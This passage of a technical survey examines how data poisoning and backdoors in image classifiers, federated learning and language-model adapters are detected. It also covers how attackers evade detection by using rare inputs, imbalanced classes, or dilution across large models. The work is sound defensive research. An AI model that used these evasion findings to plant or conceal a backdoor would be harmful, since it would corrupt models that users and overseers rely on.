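Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, measured how the amount of poison affects detection of a finished model. They define detectability through a game:

1. The defender trains one model on n clean and m poisoned images, and another on n + m clean images.
2. A coin toss decides which of the two models the detector receives, together with a small set of trusted images.
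3. The detector has to decide whether the model is poisoned.

Detectability is the share of correct answers over many rounds, which the researchers report as an AUC. Their detector first makes a repaired copy of the suspect model by retraining it on the trusted images. It then searches for a pattern that makes the original model predict some class but leaves the repaired copy's predictions correct. If it finds one that works on many images, the model is probably poisoned.

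The table shows the results for BadNets with a small picture of an apple as the trigger.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so 4,000 poisoned ones are about 0.3% of the total. On CIFAR-10, detectability stopped rising once the backdoor worked almost every time, and with 50 poisoned images the AUC was 0.76. This fits the small drop in HTell's detections at lower poison rates. A version of the attack with correct labels needed 750 poisoned images to succeed 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. With an AUC of 0.81, it was much easier to detect than the ordinary backdoor with five poisoned images, which succeeded slightly more often.

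A backdoor is easy to remove when the attacker has poisoned very little data. Lukas and Kerschbaum call an attack robust if the defender cannot repair the model without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, repairing the model lowered accuracy by about one point when ten training images were poisoned and by nearly two when 2,000 were. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, they could repair the CIFAR-10 models for all six published attacks they tested. On ImageNet, they needed 2.5%.

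A backdoor is harder to detect than label flipping largely because it needs fewer false labels, and an attacker who wants it to survive repair has to give up part of that advantage. This trade-off does not always hold. One attack on ImageNet with a specially computed trigger succeeded 46% of the time with an AUC of only 0.55, although the defender could repair the model. An attacker who controlled the training itself did better, with a success rate of at least 75% after repair and an AUC of at most 0.66. The ImageNet figures are uncertain because they come from only three models per setting. The same study found larger models easier to check.

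### Triggers and natural features

All of these detectors assume that a trigger differs from the features that belong in the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that backdoors cannot be detected without such an assumption. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. A model trained on the modified dataset was more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. Each training picture was plausible and correctly labelled, so it is unclear what a detector should flag.

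Some features act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and on CIFAR-10, antlers make other objects look like deer to a model. A detector that flags every feature with this effect would also flag much of what the model is supposed to learn. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) similarly prove that a detector that assumes nothing about the attacker cannot work in general, except when the data can take only very few values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific settings.

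The argument is less of a problem for label flipping, because a dog labelled "cat" is wrong whatever the attacker intended, and a person can see the error by comparing the label with the picture. No similar check can show that a hat does not belong on a cat.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore state their own assumptions openly. They define the strength of a feature as the effect of one more training example that contains it:

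strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average margin in favour of the labelled class on images with the feature, when k training images contain it. Their main assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in equally many images. Otherwise, some natural feature would make a better backdoor. They also assume that the model's output on an image is roughly a sum of separate contributions from the training images. Under both assumptions, the poisoned images are the group whose members most strongly support one another's labels, so the detector searches for that group.

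To estimate the contributions, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. They tested eight set-ups, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. When they checked the assumptions using the true list of poisoned images, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 0.97 in seven set-ups. In the eighth, which had a 5% poison rate, the AUC was 0.61. A random half of the dataset already contained enough triggers for the model to learn the backdoor completely, so further examples added nothing. Training on random 30% samples raised the AUC to 0.99. Heavy poisoning can hide a backdoor from a detector that measures the effect of one more example, even though it makes the finished model easier to identify as backdoored.

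The actual detector does not have the list of poisoned images, and its AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96, which was still enough to stop the attacks. After the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in the heavily poisoned case, and retrained the models, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6–3.3 points. An earlier defence called ISPL, which assumes that poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones, did slightly better in six of the set-ups, but accuracy on triggered images was only 71% in one set-up with correct labels. Spectral signatures, which worked very well in Tran and colleagues' tests, left three of the four backdoors with wrong labels largely intact.

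## Why does rare data make poisoning harder to spot?

Most detectors look for whatever is unusual, and rare data is unusual even when nobody has poisoned it. Rarity can help an attacker in three ways:

- The attacked inputs are themselves rare, so little clean data contradicts their false labels.
- The attacker relabels images from small classes as a large class, where they disappear among thousands of genuine examples.
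- The attacker's target is a small class, so the poisoned examples can outnumber the genuine ones.

Each poses a different problem for the defender, and a small target class may even make detection easier.

### Poison on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, call a set of labelled examples a p-edge-case set if

P(x) ≤ p for every input x in the set

where P is the distribution that the inputs come from, and p is small but greater than zero. The labels can be right or wrong. One of their sets consists of photographs of Southwest Airlines planes. CIFAR-10 has a class for planes but contains none with that airline's colours. In their federated experiments, false labels on such inputs planted backdoors that survived several standard defences.

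The definition excludes inputs that the distribution never produces (p = 0), such as random noise sent to an animal classifier. Wang and colleagues note that these are easier to detect than inputs from the tail. A detector can learn what ordinary data looks like and reject anything outside that range. A Southwest plane is inside the range, and a detector strict enough to reject it will also reject many harmless photographs.

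Honest clients' training data is also less likely to counteract false labels on rare inputs. If no honest client has pictures of Southwest planes, nobody corrects the false labels directly. The backdoor weakened when the researchers gave honest clients some of the rare images with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when those clients held half of them.

A backdoor must change the model's answers on attacked inputs and preserve its answers on clean ones. For backdoors made by editing the weights of one layer, Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the size of the edit. The limit rises as the attacked inputs get closer to clean ones in the network's internal representation, so inputs far from clean data may need only a small edit. The result does not cover backdoors learned in training, but it agrees with the influence-function estimate, in which parameters change easily in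 directions where clean data varies little.

### Two hardness results

Wang and colleagues also prove two results about how hard it is to find a backdoor in a finished model. In the first, the defender has the network f and a function g that labels every input correctly, and looks for a backdoor by checking whether f and g agree on every input. This check is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The proof converts any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, into a network that disagrees with g on some input exactly when the conditions can be satisfied. A fast method that always found such disagreements would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

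If that belief is correct, no fast check works for every possible network. This doesn't show that backdoors are hard to find in the networks people train, just as the worst cases of 3-SAT don't prevent software from solving many large practical ones. The result also isn't specific to rare inputs or backdoors, because a model trained on flipped labels differs from g too, as does any cleanly trained model that makes a mistake.

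The second result does depend on rarity. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over an n-dimensional cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. One function is zero everywhere. The other is

max(0, average of the coordinates − t)

so the two differ only where the average exceeds the threshold t. The proof sketch sets t at 1/2, which would make them differ on half the cube, but the argument works with a higher threshold. With t = 3/4, a standard inequality limits the region to a share of e^(−n/8). For an input with 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, that is less than one part in 10^42. Both functions are flat everywhere else, so their gradients are zero and a search that follows gradients gets no hint of where to go.

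The construction shows that a backdoor can be invisible to this kind of search, but not that training on poisoned data produces such a backdoor. Photographs aren't spread evenly over a cube, and trained networks are rarely flat. A defender who could read the second function's weights would also see the threshold immediately. The result is therefore a warning about behavioural detectors that search for a trigger from random starting points, and has little bearing on a defender who can inspect the training examples or the clients' updates.

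### Honest clients with rare data

A server that inspects updates can mistake an honest client with rare data for an attacker, because both send unusual updates. This is probably one reason FL-Defender protected poorly against backdoors on CIFAR-10 data spread unevenly across clients.

Wang and colleagues tested this problem by giving Southwest photographs to the attacker and, with correct labels, to ten honest clients. Two hundred clients shared the CIFAR-10 training data, and ten took part in each round. The server used Krum, which adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. Krum never selected a client that held Southwest photographs, whether honest or malicious. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest totals, occasionally selected such clients, but only when more than one honest client with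 these photographs took part in the same round.

In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra photographs of planes from WOW, a different airline, all correctly labelled. Krum kept out the attacker's backdoor but also rejected this client, and the final model recognised WOW planes poorly. Without Krum, the model recognised them better but also learned the backdoor. The filter can even remove honest clients whose correctly labelled rare images can weaken a backdoor on those images.

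A model can lose an entire class in the same way. In *A Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on Long-Tailed Data*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran a small experiment on MNIST in which only one client in ten had any zeros, and it had a tenth as many zeros as images of other digits. A malicious client had equally few zeros and gave them false labels. Multi-Krum discarded both the malicious client and the honest client with zeros, and the final model scored 87.29%. Plain averaging, which kept both, scored 87.44%. Both methods had essentially lost the class, since zeros make up 9.8% of the MNIST test set and a model that never recognises them can score at most 90.2%.

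Jiang and colleagues then added a step to reconsider rejected updates. For each one, the server builds a trial model that includes the update, and every client tests that model on local data. If at least half the clients find that the trial model does no worse than the model without the update, the server restores the update. This raised overall accuracy to 95.51% and accuracy on zeros to as much as 81.6%, and after about 20 rounds the vote reliably excluded the malicious client.

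However, the clients' test images came from a balanced set that included zeros. A client without any zeros couldn't have told whether an update improved or damaged the model's ability to recognise them. Voting worked here because the voters had data that the training set lacked, and clients in a real federation might not have that data.

In tests on real hospital data, institutions lost influence when their updates lay far from the others, and these were not always the smallest institutions. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight ways of combining updates, most of them designed to resist malicious clients, on three medical datasets divided among four to six hospitals or regions. On heart disease data, several of the resistant methods gave the least influence to the Swiss hospital, which had 6% of the training data. On breast cancer and skin lesion data, they tended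 to give less influence to larger institutions.

Malkani also measured how much of the apparent damage from an attack comes from losing the attacker's honest data, by pairing each run that included a malicious hospital with one in which that hospital took no part. The attacks included flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise. When the largest hospital attacked, methods that ignore client size lost 7.5–10.4 percentage points on skin lesions from the missing honest data and only 2.3–3.8 from the attack itself. On heart disease, the missing data lowered accuracy by 15.0–19.1 points, while the attack changed it by at most 2.6. In a small federation, a filter that wrongly excludes a hospital can do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop.

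Trying to treat clients fairly can make filtering harder. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q, which gives more influence to clients that the model serves badly. With q = 1, a client with four times another's loss multiplies its update by four times as much. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the server then cannot use size alone to distinguish an honest client with a high loss from an attacker who enlarges its update. It proposes that the server use a small trusted set of labelled examples to work out what mix of classes could have produced each update.

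Wrongly flagged clients can also face harms beyond the model itself. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damaged reputations, exclusion from later projects and lost payments. Over time, this could drive away the participants whose data the federation most needs.

### Clients with only one class

Uneven data can also make a malicious update look ordinary. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* studied an extreme case with 100 clients, each holding only one of the ten MNIST digits. Ten clients had sevens, and four of those labelled their sevens as ones. The researchers plotted the gradients for the output neurons for seven and one. The updates clustered by digit, and the four malicious updates formed a cluster close to that of the honest clients with ones.

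The error formula explains why. Suppose the model is still unsure and gives every digit a probability of 0.1.

| Client | Error at the "7" neuron | Error at the "1" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with sevens | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Honest, with ones | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Malicious, with sevens labelled as ones | +0.1 | −0.9 |

At first, the malicious client produces the same errors as an honest client that has pictures of ones. Their updates differ only because pictures of sevens and ones produce different activations. Once the model recognises both digits, the malicious client's errors become much larger than the honest client's, but they keep the same signs.

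The defence in this paper needs a different filter when each client holds only one class. If clients hold a mixture of classes, it splits the updates into two groups and discards the one that is smaller or more tightly packed. With one class per client, it lets the number of groups vary, looks for two groups whose largest gradients belong to the same output neuron, and discards the smaller of those two.

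That rule assumes that there are fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class. If the class is rare, a handful of attackers can outnumber the honest clients that have it, and the server then discards the honest group. The defence also rejects any update that isn't in a group of at least two. This lets it catch a lone attacker, but it would also exclude an honest client that is the only one with a rare class.

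### Small classes relabelled as a large one

A defender who can see the training examples doesn't have to infer a client's data from its update, but imbalance can still hide the poison. *RPP* examined backdoors in which the attacker adds a trigger to images from small classes and labels them as the largest class. In the MNIST tests, all the images of zeros were kept, and the other nine digits were reduced equally. The table lists the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, in percent.

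| Imbalance ratio | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8 / 10.4 | 88.1 / 38.0 | 98.9 / 17.5 |
| 10 | 57.2 / 8.9 | 97.5 / 53.1 | 100.0 / 56.8 |
| 100 | 31.5 / 0.8 | 33.3 / 52.7 | 100.0 / 84.3 |
| 200 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 |

Activation clustering gradually stopped finding the poison. SCALE-UP still found all of it at a ratio of 100, but it also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. At a ratio of 200, none of the three methods flagged more than a tiny share of either the poisoned or the clean images.

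Activation clustering fails because the poisoned images are too small a part of the large class. At a ratio of 200, MNIST has about 5,900 zeros and 30 images of each other digit. A poison rate of 0.3% is then 18 images, all labeled "0", which was enough for the attack to succeed more than 95% of the time. If a detector splits the images with that label into two groups, the 18 poisoned ones barely affect where the split falls, and the detector will probably separate the zeros by something ordinary, such as their slant.

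Spectral signatures have the same difficulty. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the average poisoned image is far enough from the average clean one. The distance they proved sufficient is about 45σ when 0.3% of a class is poisoned, compared with 11σ at 5%. The small classes also make detection harder, because a detector that needs typical values for each class has to estimate them from 30 images.

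SCALE-UP examines images one at a time, so its false alarms have a different cause. It flags an image as triggered if the prediction stays the same when the image is brightened. A model trained mostly on zeros tends to predict "0" even when a clean image is brightened, so its clean predictions look as stable as triggered ones. This explains why false alarms rise up to a ratio of 100, but not why they almost disappear at 200.

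Having fewer poisoned images may also explain part of the decline. Shrinking nine classes shrinks the whole dataset, so a fixed poison rate produces fewer poisoned images. A rate of 0.3% is about 98 images at a ratio of 2, but 18 at a ratio of 200. Some detectors might have done worse with 18 poisoned images even in a balanced dataset.

### Testing each image against its own noise

The detector that *RPP* proposes, also called RPP, avoids statistics for whole classes. It adds random noise to an image several times and measures how much the model's probabilities change:

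score = average over noisy copies of the largest change in any class's probability

Suppose a model gives an image of a dog with a white square a cat probability of 0.98, and gives three noisy copies 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97. If no other class changes more, the image's score is (0.03 + 0.08 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.04. An ordinary dog image whose dog probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10 scores 0.67. As with SCALE-UP, a stable prediction is suspicious, so the detector looks for low scores.

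The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then sets the threshold with a small set of clean images:

1. Compute the score of each of the n clean images.
2. Choose α, roughly the false positive rate to accept.
3. Set the threshold at the clean score whose rank from the bottom is α(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Flag every training image that scores at or below the threshold.

With 100 clean images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the sixth-lowest clean score. It adjusts to the model, a feature SCALE-UP lacked. If imbalance makes all predictions more stable, the clean scores fall and the threshold falls with them. In one set of experiments, the threshold was around 0.5 for balanced data and around 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200.

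The method comes with a limit on false alarms:

false positive rate ≤ α + 1/(n + 1)

which is 6.0% for these settings. The limit holds on average over possible choices of clean images, and it assumes that the images under inspection, if clean, are interchangeable with those that set the threshold. In a test that drew both from the same pool of unused images, the false positive rate stayed below the limit. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, it ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%. A likely reason is that the preliminary model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the clean set. Its predictions for training images may be more stable, which would give even clean ones suspiciously low scores.

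The paper also offers a guarantee of detection. It says that RPP is certain to detect a trigger δ, if the preliminary model has learned it, whenever

size of δ ≥ σ × [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. p is the target-class probability of the triggered image, ζ is an upper limit on that image's score, and q is an upper limit on the chance that a noisy copy of the original image already gets the target class.

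The published proof finds a lower limit on the score, which shows only that an image with a score of at most ζ must have a trigger at least this large. To guarantee detection, it would need an upper limit showing that every trigger of this size gives a low enough score. The evidence that RPP works as a detector therefore comes from its experiments.

Those results are good for simple triggers. On MNIST, with clean images drawn in the same proportions as the training data, RPP caught every poisoned image at a ratio of 200 and flagged 6.7% of clean ones. The next table shows true and false positive rates for BadNets on CIFAR-10. IBD-PSC, another detector that tests images individually, checks whether a prediction stays the same when the network's parameters are scaled up.

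| Detector | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 50.8 / 3.8 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SCALE-UP | 95.9 / 84.3 | 90.7 / 45.3 | 67.3 / 54.1 |
| IBD-PSC | 91.2 / 14.1 | 85.4 / 12.0 | 51.7 / 17.8 |
| RPP | 96.7 / 3.2 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 83.3 / 14.3 |

At a ratio of 200, all three detectors that test individual images caught at least half of the poison, while activation clustering caught none. This supports the explanation that relying on statistics for whole classes weakens detection. RPP outperformed the 12 other detectors in the study against each of ten attacks at that ratio, but sometimes only slightly, and its true positive rate ranged from 41.5% to 83.3%. When attackers tailored their poison to RPP's test, RPP caught 46.5–59.7% of it at the same ratio.

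Artificially shrunken classes may not resemble natural ones, so the researchers also used ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose class sizes vary naturally. RPP caught 74.8–87.1% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 10.9–24.3% of the clean ones.

These false positive rates are high for such rare poison. If 0.3% of images are poisoned, and a detector flags 83.3% of them and 14.3% of the rest, fewer than one in 50 flagged images is poisoned. But RPP's false alarms may do less harm than those of a filter that removes outliers. RPP flags images with stable predictions, and a biased model's predictions are probably most stable on the largest class, where losing images matters least. The study reports only overall rates, so this is a guess.

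### A small class as the target

If the attacker instead labels the poisoned images as a small class, those images can make up much or even most of it. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, which contains roughly 14,000 images, 100 of them in the smallest class. Poisoning 1% of the dataset would add about 140 images to those 100.

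A backdoor can be easier to learn when its target class is small. The WaNet attack succeeded 96.6% of the time with a small target class and 95.1% with a large one. Pang and colleagues suggest that a model more easily links the trigger to a class in which most examples carry it.

The poison should also be easier to separate from the genuine images. In the formula for spectral signatures, the variance that the trigger adds is proportional to ε(1 − ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the class. The value of ε(1 − ε) is 0.003 when 18 poisoned images are added to 5,900 genuine zeros and 0.24 when 140 are added to 100, about 80 times as much.

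A defender who finds two groups in a class still doesn't know which one is poisoned. With 140 poisoned and 100 genuine images, the class average lies 58% of the way from the genuine group to the poisoned one. The genuine images are farther from the average, so a spectral filter would delete them first. A detector that flags the smaller group would make the same mistake. With a few trusted images of the class, the defender could identify the genuine group. Even a rough idea of how common the class should be would help, since 240 images where 100 were expected would be a warning sign.

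The only detection figures for this case in these studies come from RPP, which uses neither groups nor class sizes. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at an imbalance ratio of 200, about 16 poisoned images joined 25 genuine ones in the small target class. RPP caught 90.0% of the poison and flagged 6.0% of clean images, compared with 83.3% and 14.3% when the target was the large class. At a ratio of 10, it did slightly worse with the small target (93.4% and 10.1%) than with the large one (96.7% and 3.2%). A small target class may therefore help RPP when the imbalance is severe. Methods that compare groups within a class stand to gain most, but they still need a way to tell which group is genuine.

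Small target classes also limit backdoors with correct labels, because the attacker can alter only images that belong to the class. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10, one such attack succeeded 86.7% of the time with a large target class but 33.7% with a small one, and another fell from 90.8% to 41.4%. The second attack still succeeded 90.1% of the time against small classes in CIFAR-100, where the imbalance ratio was only 10. Where small classes do sharply reduce the success rate, they prevent some of the backdoors that are hardest for a defender to find.

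### False labels in small classes

Class imbalance can make label flipping much harder to detect. Relabelling every dog changes 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, but only 1% in a dataset of 5,000 cats and 50 dogs. The model's parameters should therefore change less, and if the test set has the same mix, overall accuracy can fall by only about one percentage point. Measuring accuracy for each class would still show the damage if the test set contains enough dogs.

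Checks based on loss can fail completely when a class is rare. If the model has seen so few dogs that it gives each one a dog probability of 0.1 and a cat probability of 0.9, a correctly labelled dog has a loss of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3. A dog falsely labelled "cat" has a loss of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.1. A defender who deletes the images with the highest loss would delete the correctly labelled dogs and keep the mislabelled ones.

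Comparing an image's label with its neighbours' labels has a similar weakness. If a class has only four images, at most three of an image's ten nearest neighbours can share its label. At least 70% of the neighbours then have a different label, even when the image's own label is right.

Honest labeling mistakes also tend to run in the direction an attacker might choose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* that people often mistake rare things for common ones. For example, someone may label a chest X-ray of a collapsed lung "pneumonia". Many errors in one direction would be a reason to suspect an attack in a balanced dataset, but they are much weaker evidence if most errors naturally run from small classes to large ones.

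Chen and colleagues simulated such errors on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 10. The false labels made the small classes look even smaller. The table compares ordinary training with Co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each selects low-loss examples for the other.

| Noise level | Apparent imbalance ratio | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
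| 10% | 12 | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 15 | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| 30% | 20 | 65.8% | 37.7% |
| 40% | 25 | 59.4% | 29.6% |

Co-teaching helped at the lowest noise level but did far more harm than good at the others. One would expect this if it kept mislabelled images from the small classes and discarded correctly labelled ones.

Two papers from 2026 describe the same conflict. According to *CARE* (2026), methods for finding false labels usually assume classes of similar size and tend to discard useful examples from small ones, while methods for uneven classes assume that labels are correct and so can amplify false labels in small classes. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) adds that heavy label noise distorts the model's internal features, making them less useful for telling mislabelled examples from rare ones. Features from a model that was not trained on the suspect labels, like those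 that worked well for Dey and Islam, might avoid some of this distortion.

These studies examine accidental errors and mostly report the accuracy of the final model. They don't measure how often a detector catches deliberate flips in small classes or how many clean images it flags. Jiang and colleagues did test a deliberate attack on a rare class, but with only one malicious client.

*RPP* also reports a test of DPA, a defence that limits the harm from flipped labels without trying to find them. DPA divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote, so each false label can affect only one vote. With nine flipped labels and 50 parts, the share of CIFAR-10 test images whose correct classification DPA could guarantee fell from 56.2% on balanced data to 14.8% at an imbalance ratio of 200. At that ratio each small class has 25 images, so at least half of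 the 50 models train on no examples of it. The large class makes up 10% of the test images, so DPA could guarantee almost nothing for the other nine classes. Most of that loss probably came from the lack of data rather than the nine false labels.

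## Why can a larger model hide poisoning in its weights?

Rare data helps an attacker by making honest updates differ more from one another. A larger model may do the same by adding millions of parameters in which honest updates differ but which the attack changes little. This is Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's third claim. A short calculation shows how strong the effect could be and what it depends on.

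### How a fixed shift gets lost

Suppose a model has D parameters and honest updates vary around a common average, independently in each parameter, with standard deviation σ. Poisoning adds a shift of length s to an update. The server doesn't know the direction of the shift, so it uses the distances between updates to look for one unusually far from the rest.

In each parameter, the difference between two honest updates has a variance of 2σ². The expected squared distance between them is therefore

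2Dσ²

Each of the D squared differences has a variance of 8σ⁴. These variances add up, so the squared distance has a standard deviation of

σ² × √(8D)

If one of the two updates comes from an attacker, the expected squared distance rises by s². In standard deviations, the poisoned update stands out by

z = s² / (σ² × √(8D))

Let s = 1 and σ = 0.01. In a model with 22,000 parameters, poisoning raises the expected squared distance from 4.4 to 5.4. That increase is about 24 times the normal spread of 0.04 (z ≈ 24). With 11 million parameters, the distance rises from 2,200 to 2,201, but the normal spread is 0.94, so z is only about 1.1. In the larger model, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest pairs would catch only about 28% of the pairs that include an attacker.

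The other two quantities affect z more than D does. If an attack moves the parameters half as far, or if uneven data doubles σ, z falls to a quarter. The model would have to be 16 times larger to reduce z by the same amount.

If the defender knows that the whole shift lies in k particular parameters, it can ignore the rest, and k replaces D in the formula. The two output neurons that matter in a dog-to-cat attack have 1,026 parameters in a ResNet-18, which gives a z of about 110 however large the rest of the network is. Examining only those neurons gives a higher z than examining the whole update as long as they hold more than √(k/D) of s², or about 1% for 1,026 parameters out of 11 million. A defender who knew the exact direction of the shift could do almost as well with the whole update by measuring each update along that direction alone. Honest updates have a standard deviation of σ in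 that direction, so the attacker's would stand out by s/σ = 100 standard deviations.

The argument assumes that s and σ stay the same as the model grows. If poisoning moved every parameter by a similar amount, s² would grow in proportion to D, and larger models would be easier to check. They would also be easier to check if honest updates varied less per parameter in larger models, so that their total variation stayed constant. Dilution hides the attack only if s²/σ² grows more slowly than √D.

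Real parameters also don't vary independently. When many of them move together, distances between honest updates vary more than the formula predicts, so plain distance is a worse test. But there are then many directions in which honest updates hardly vary, and a server with enough honest updates could find those directions and look for the attack there.

### Label flipping in a small and a large network

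In 2022, *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* compared a network with about 22,000 parameters, trained on MNIST, with a ResNet-18 with about 11 million, trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the data was spread evenly across clients, and 30% of clients flipped labels, from seven to one on MNIST and from dog to cat on CIFAR-10. The researchers plotted each update along the two directions in which the updates varied most.

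In the small network, honest and malicious updates separated easily in plots of either the whole update or the output layer alone. In the ResNet-18, the two groups no longer separated in plots of the whole update, but they were still clearly distinct in the output layer. Dilution therefore affects label flipping as well as backdoors. According to the paper, this happens because the attack's errors mix with unrelated ones as they propagate back through the network, and because early layers mostly extract features shared by all classes.

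To measure the effect directly, the researchers had one CIFAR-10 client train twice on the same pictures, once with correct labels and once with the cats labelled as dogs. The lengths below are for updates divided by the step size.

| Part of the update | Length, correct labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
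| Cat and dog neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

A filter that compared the direction of whole updates would measure almost no difference between the two updates, even though they point in largely opposite directions at the cat and dog neurons.

The number of parameters explains only part of this. If the other layers had moved as much per parameter as the output layer did, the whole update would have had a length of about 3,400, but it was a hundred times longer. The angle is so small mainly because both updates share a huge change in the earlier layers, which a server can remove by subtracting the average update. The plots are better evidence of dilution than the angle is, because the ResNet-18 updates still overlapped after the plotting method had subtracted the average.

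The lengths and angles also show that most of the difference between the two updates lies outside the output layer. The whole updates differ by about 2,500 and their output layers by about 100, although some of the 2,500 may come from randomness in training. The cat and dog neurons contain only about 0.1% of the squared difference, well below the simple model's break-even share of 1%. They are still the best place to look, probably because honest updates vary much less there than in the earlier layers. The simple model uses the same σ everywhere, so it doesn't account for this.

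Filters that compare whole updates failed where these measurements suggest they would. When the digits were spread evenly across clients, Multi-Krum and two methods based on medians and trimmed averages stopped the attack even with 40% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, all three did worse as the number of attackers grew. The paper's defence, which uses only the two relevant output neurons, worked on both datasets.

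The same happened with a third network, which has about 12 million parameters and classifies film reviews. With 40% of clients malicious, the model protected by Multi-Krum failed to recognise any positive reviews in any round. FoolsGold, which looks only at the output layer, worked well on the reviews. It also generally held up on evenly spread CIFAR-10 data, but it failed almost completely on the small network when the digits were evenly spread, because honest updates were so alike that it penalised them.

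Uneven data made separation harder in both networks. In the ResNet-18, even the whole output layer no longer gave a clear separation, but the two relevant neurons still did.

These experiments differed in much more than network size. CIFAR-10 pictures vary more than MNIST digits, and dogs look more like cats than sevens look like ones. The MNIST data was split among 100 clients and the CIFAR-10 data among 20, so a CIFAR-10 client took about 240 training steps per round and an MNIST client about 30. The CIFAR-10 steps were also ten times larger, so honest clients' models can diverge more. The paper attributes some of the filters' success to MNIST's low variability. Training both networks on the same data with the same clients would show how much of the effect comes from size.

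### Adapters for a 1.5-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model

Lelle's 2026 comparison was much more controlled. The adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the same task, trigger, rank and number of training steps, and each corrected 196 matrices. For each adapter, Lelle calculated how much the norms varied across those matrices. This statistic had perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters on the smaller model. The table gives its values in millionths.

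| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Range, clean | 102.4–105.2 | 57.8–63.2 |
| Range, poisoned | 106.2–111.9 | 57.3–64.2 |
| Average shift from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | about 4.2 | about 0.26 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The signal shrank to about a ninth and the noise roughly doubled. With the threshold set just high enough to avoid flagging any of the four clean adapters, the statistic detected 8 of the 19 poisoned ones. Lelle tried 18 other summaries of the weights, and the best had an AUC of 0.70 and detected nine.

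The signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of 16, which is more than the dilution formula can explain. An adapter of this kind has roughly 18 million trainable weights on the smaller model and 40 million on the larger one, which would lower z by a factor of only 1.5. Using the sizes of the full models, which differ about fivefold, would raise that factor only to 2.2. The formula describes distances between updates, so it applies only loosely to a spread of norms, but the gap is too large for this mismatch to be the whole explanation.

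Lelle's tests with other adapter ranks also count against a simple effect of parameter count. Going from rank 8 to rank 32 on the 1.5B model quadruples the size of the adapter, yet the statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at ranks 8, 16 and 32, and the average gap between the groups didn't shrink noticeably. The evidence is limited because each of the two new ranks had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few, a useless statistic would score all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones one time in twenty at a given rank.

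### What else could explain the drop

The random seed affected the 7B results more than the poison did. Across all poison counts, adapters trained with seed 1 scored 57.3 to 60.0 millionths, and those trained with seed 42 scored 62.3 to 64.2. Every poisoned adapter with seed 1 scored below the clean adapter with seed 42. Lelle attributes this noise to the random starting weights. But the seed also determined the order of the training examples and which ones were poisoned, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

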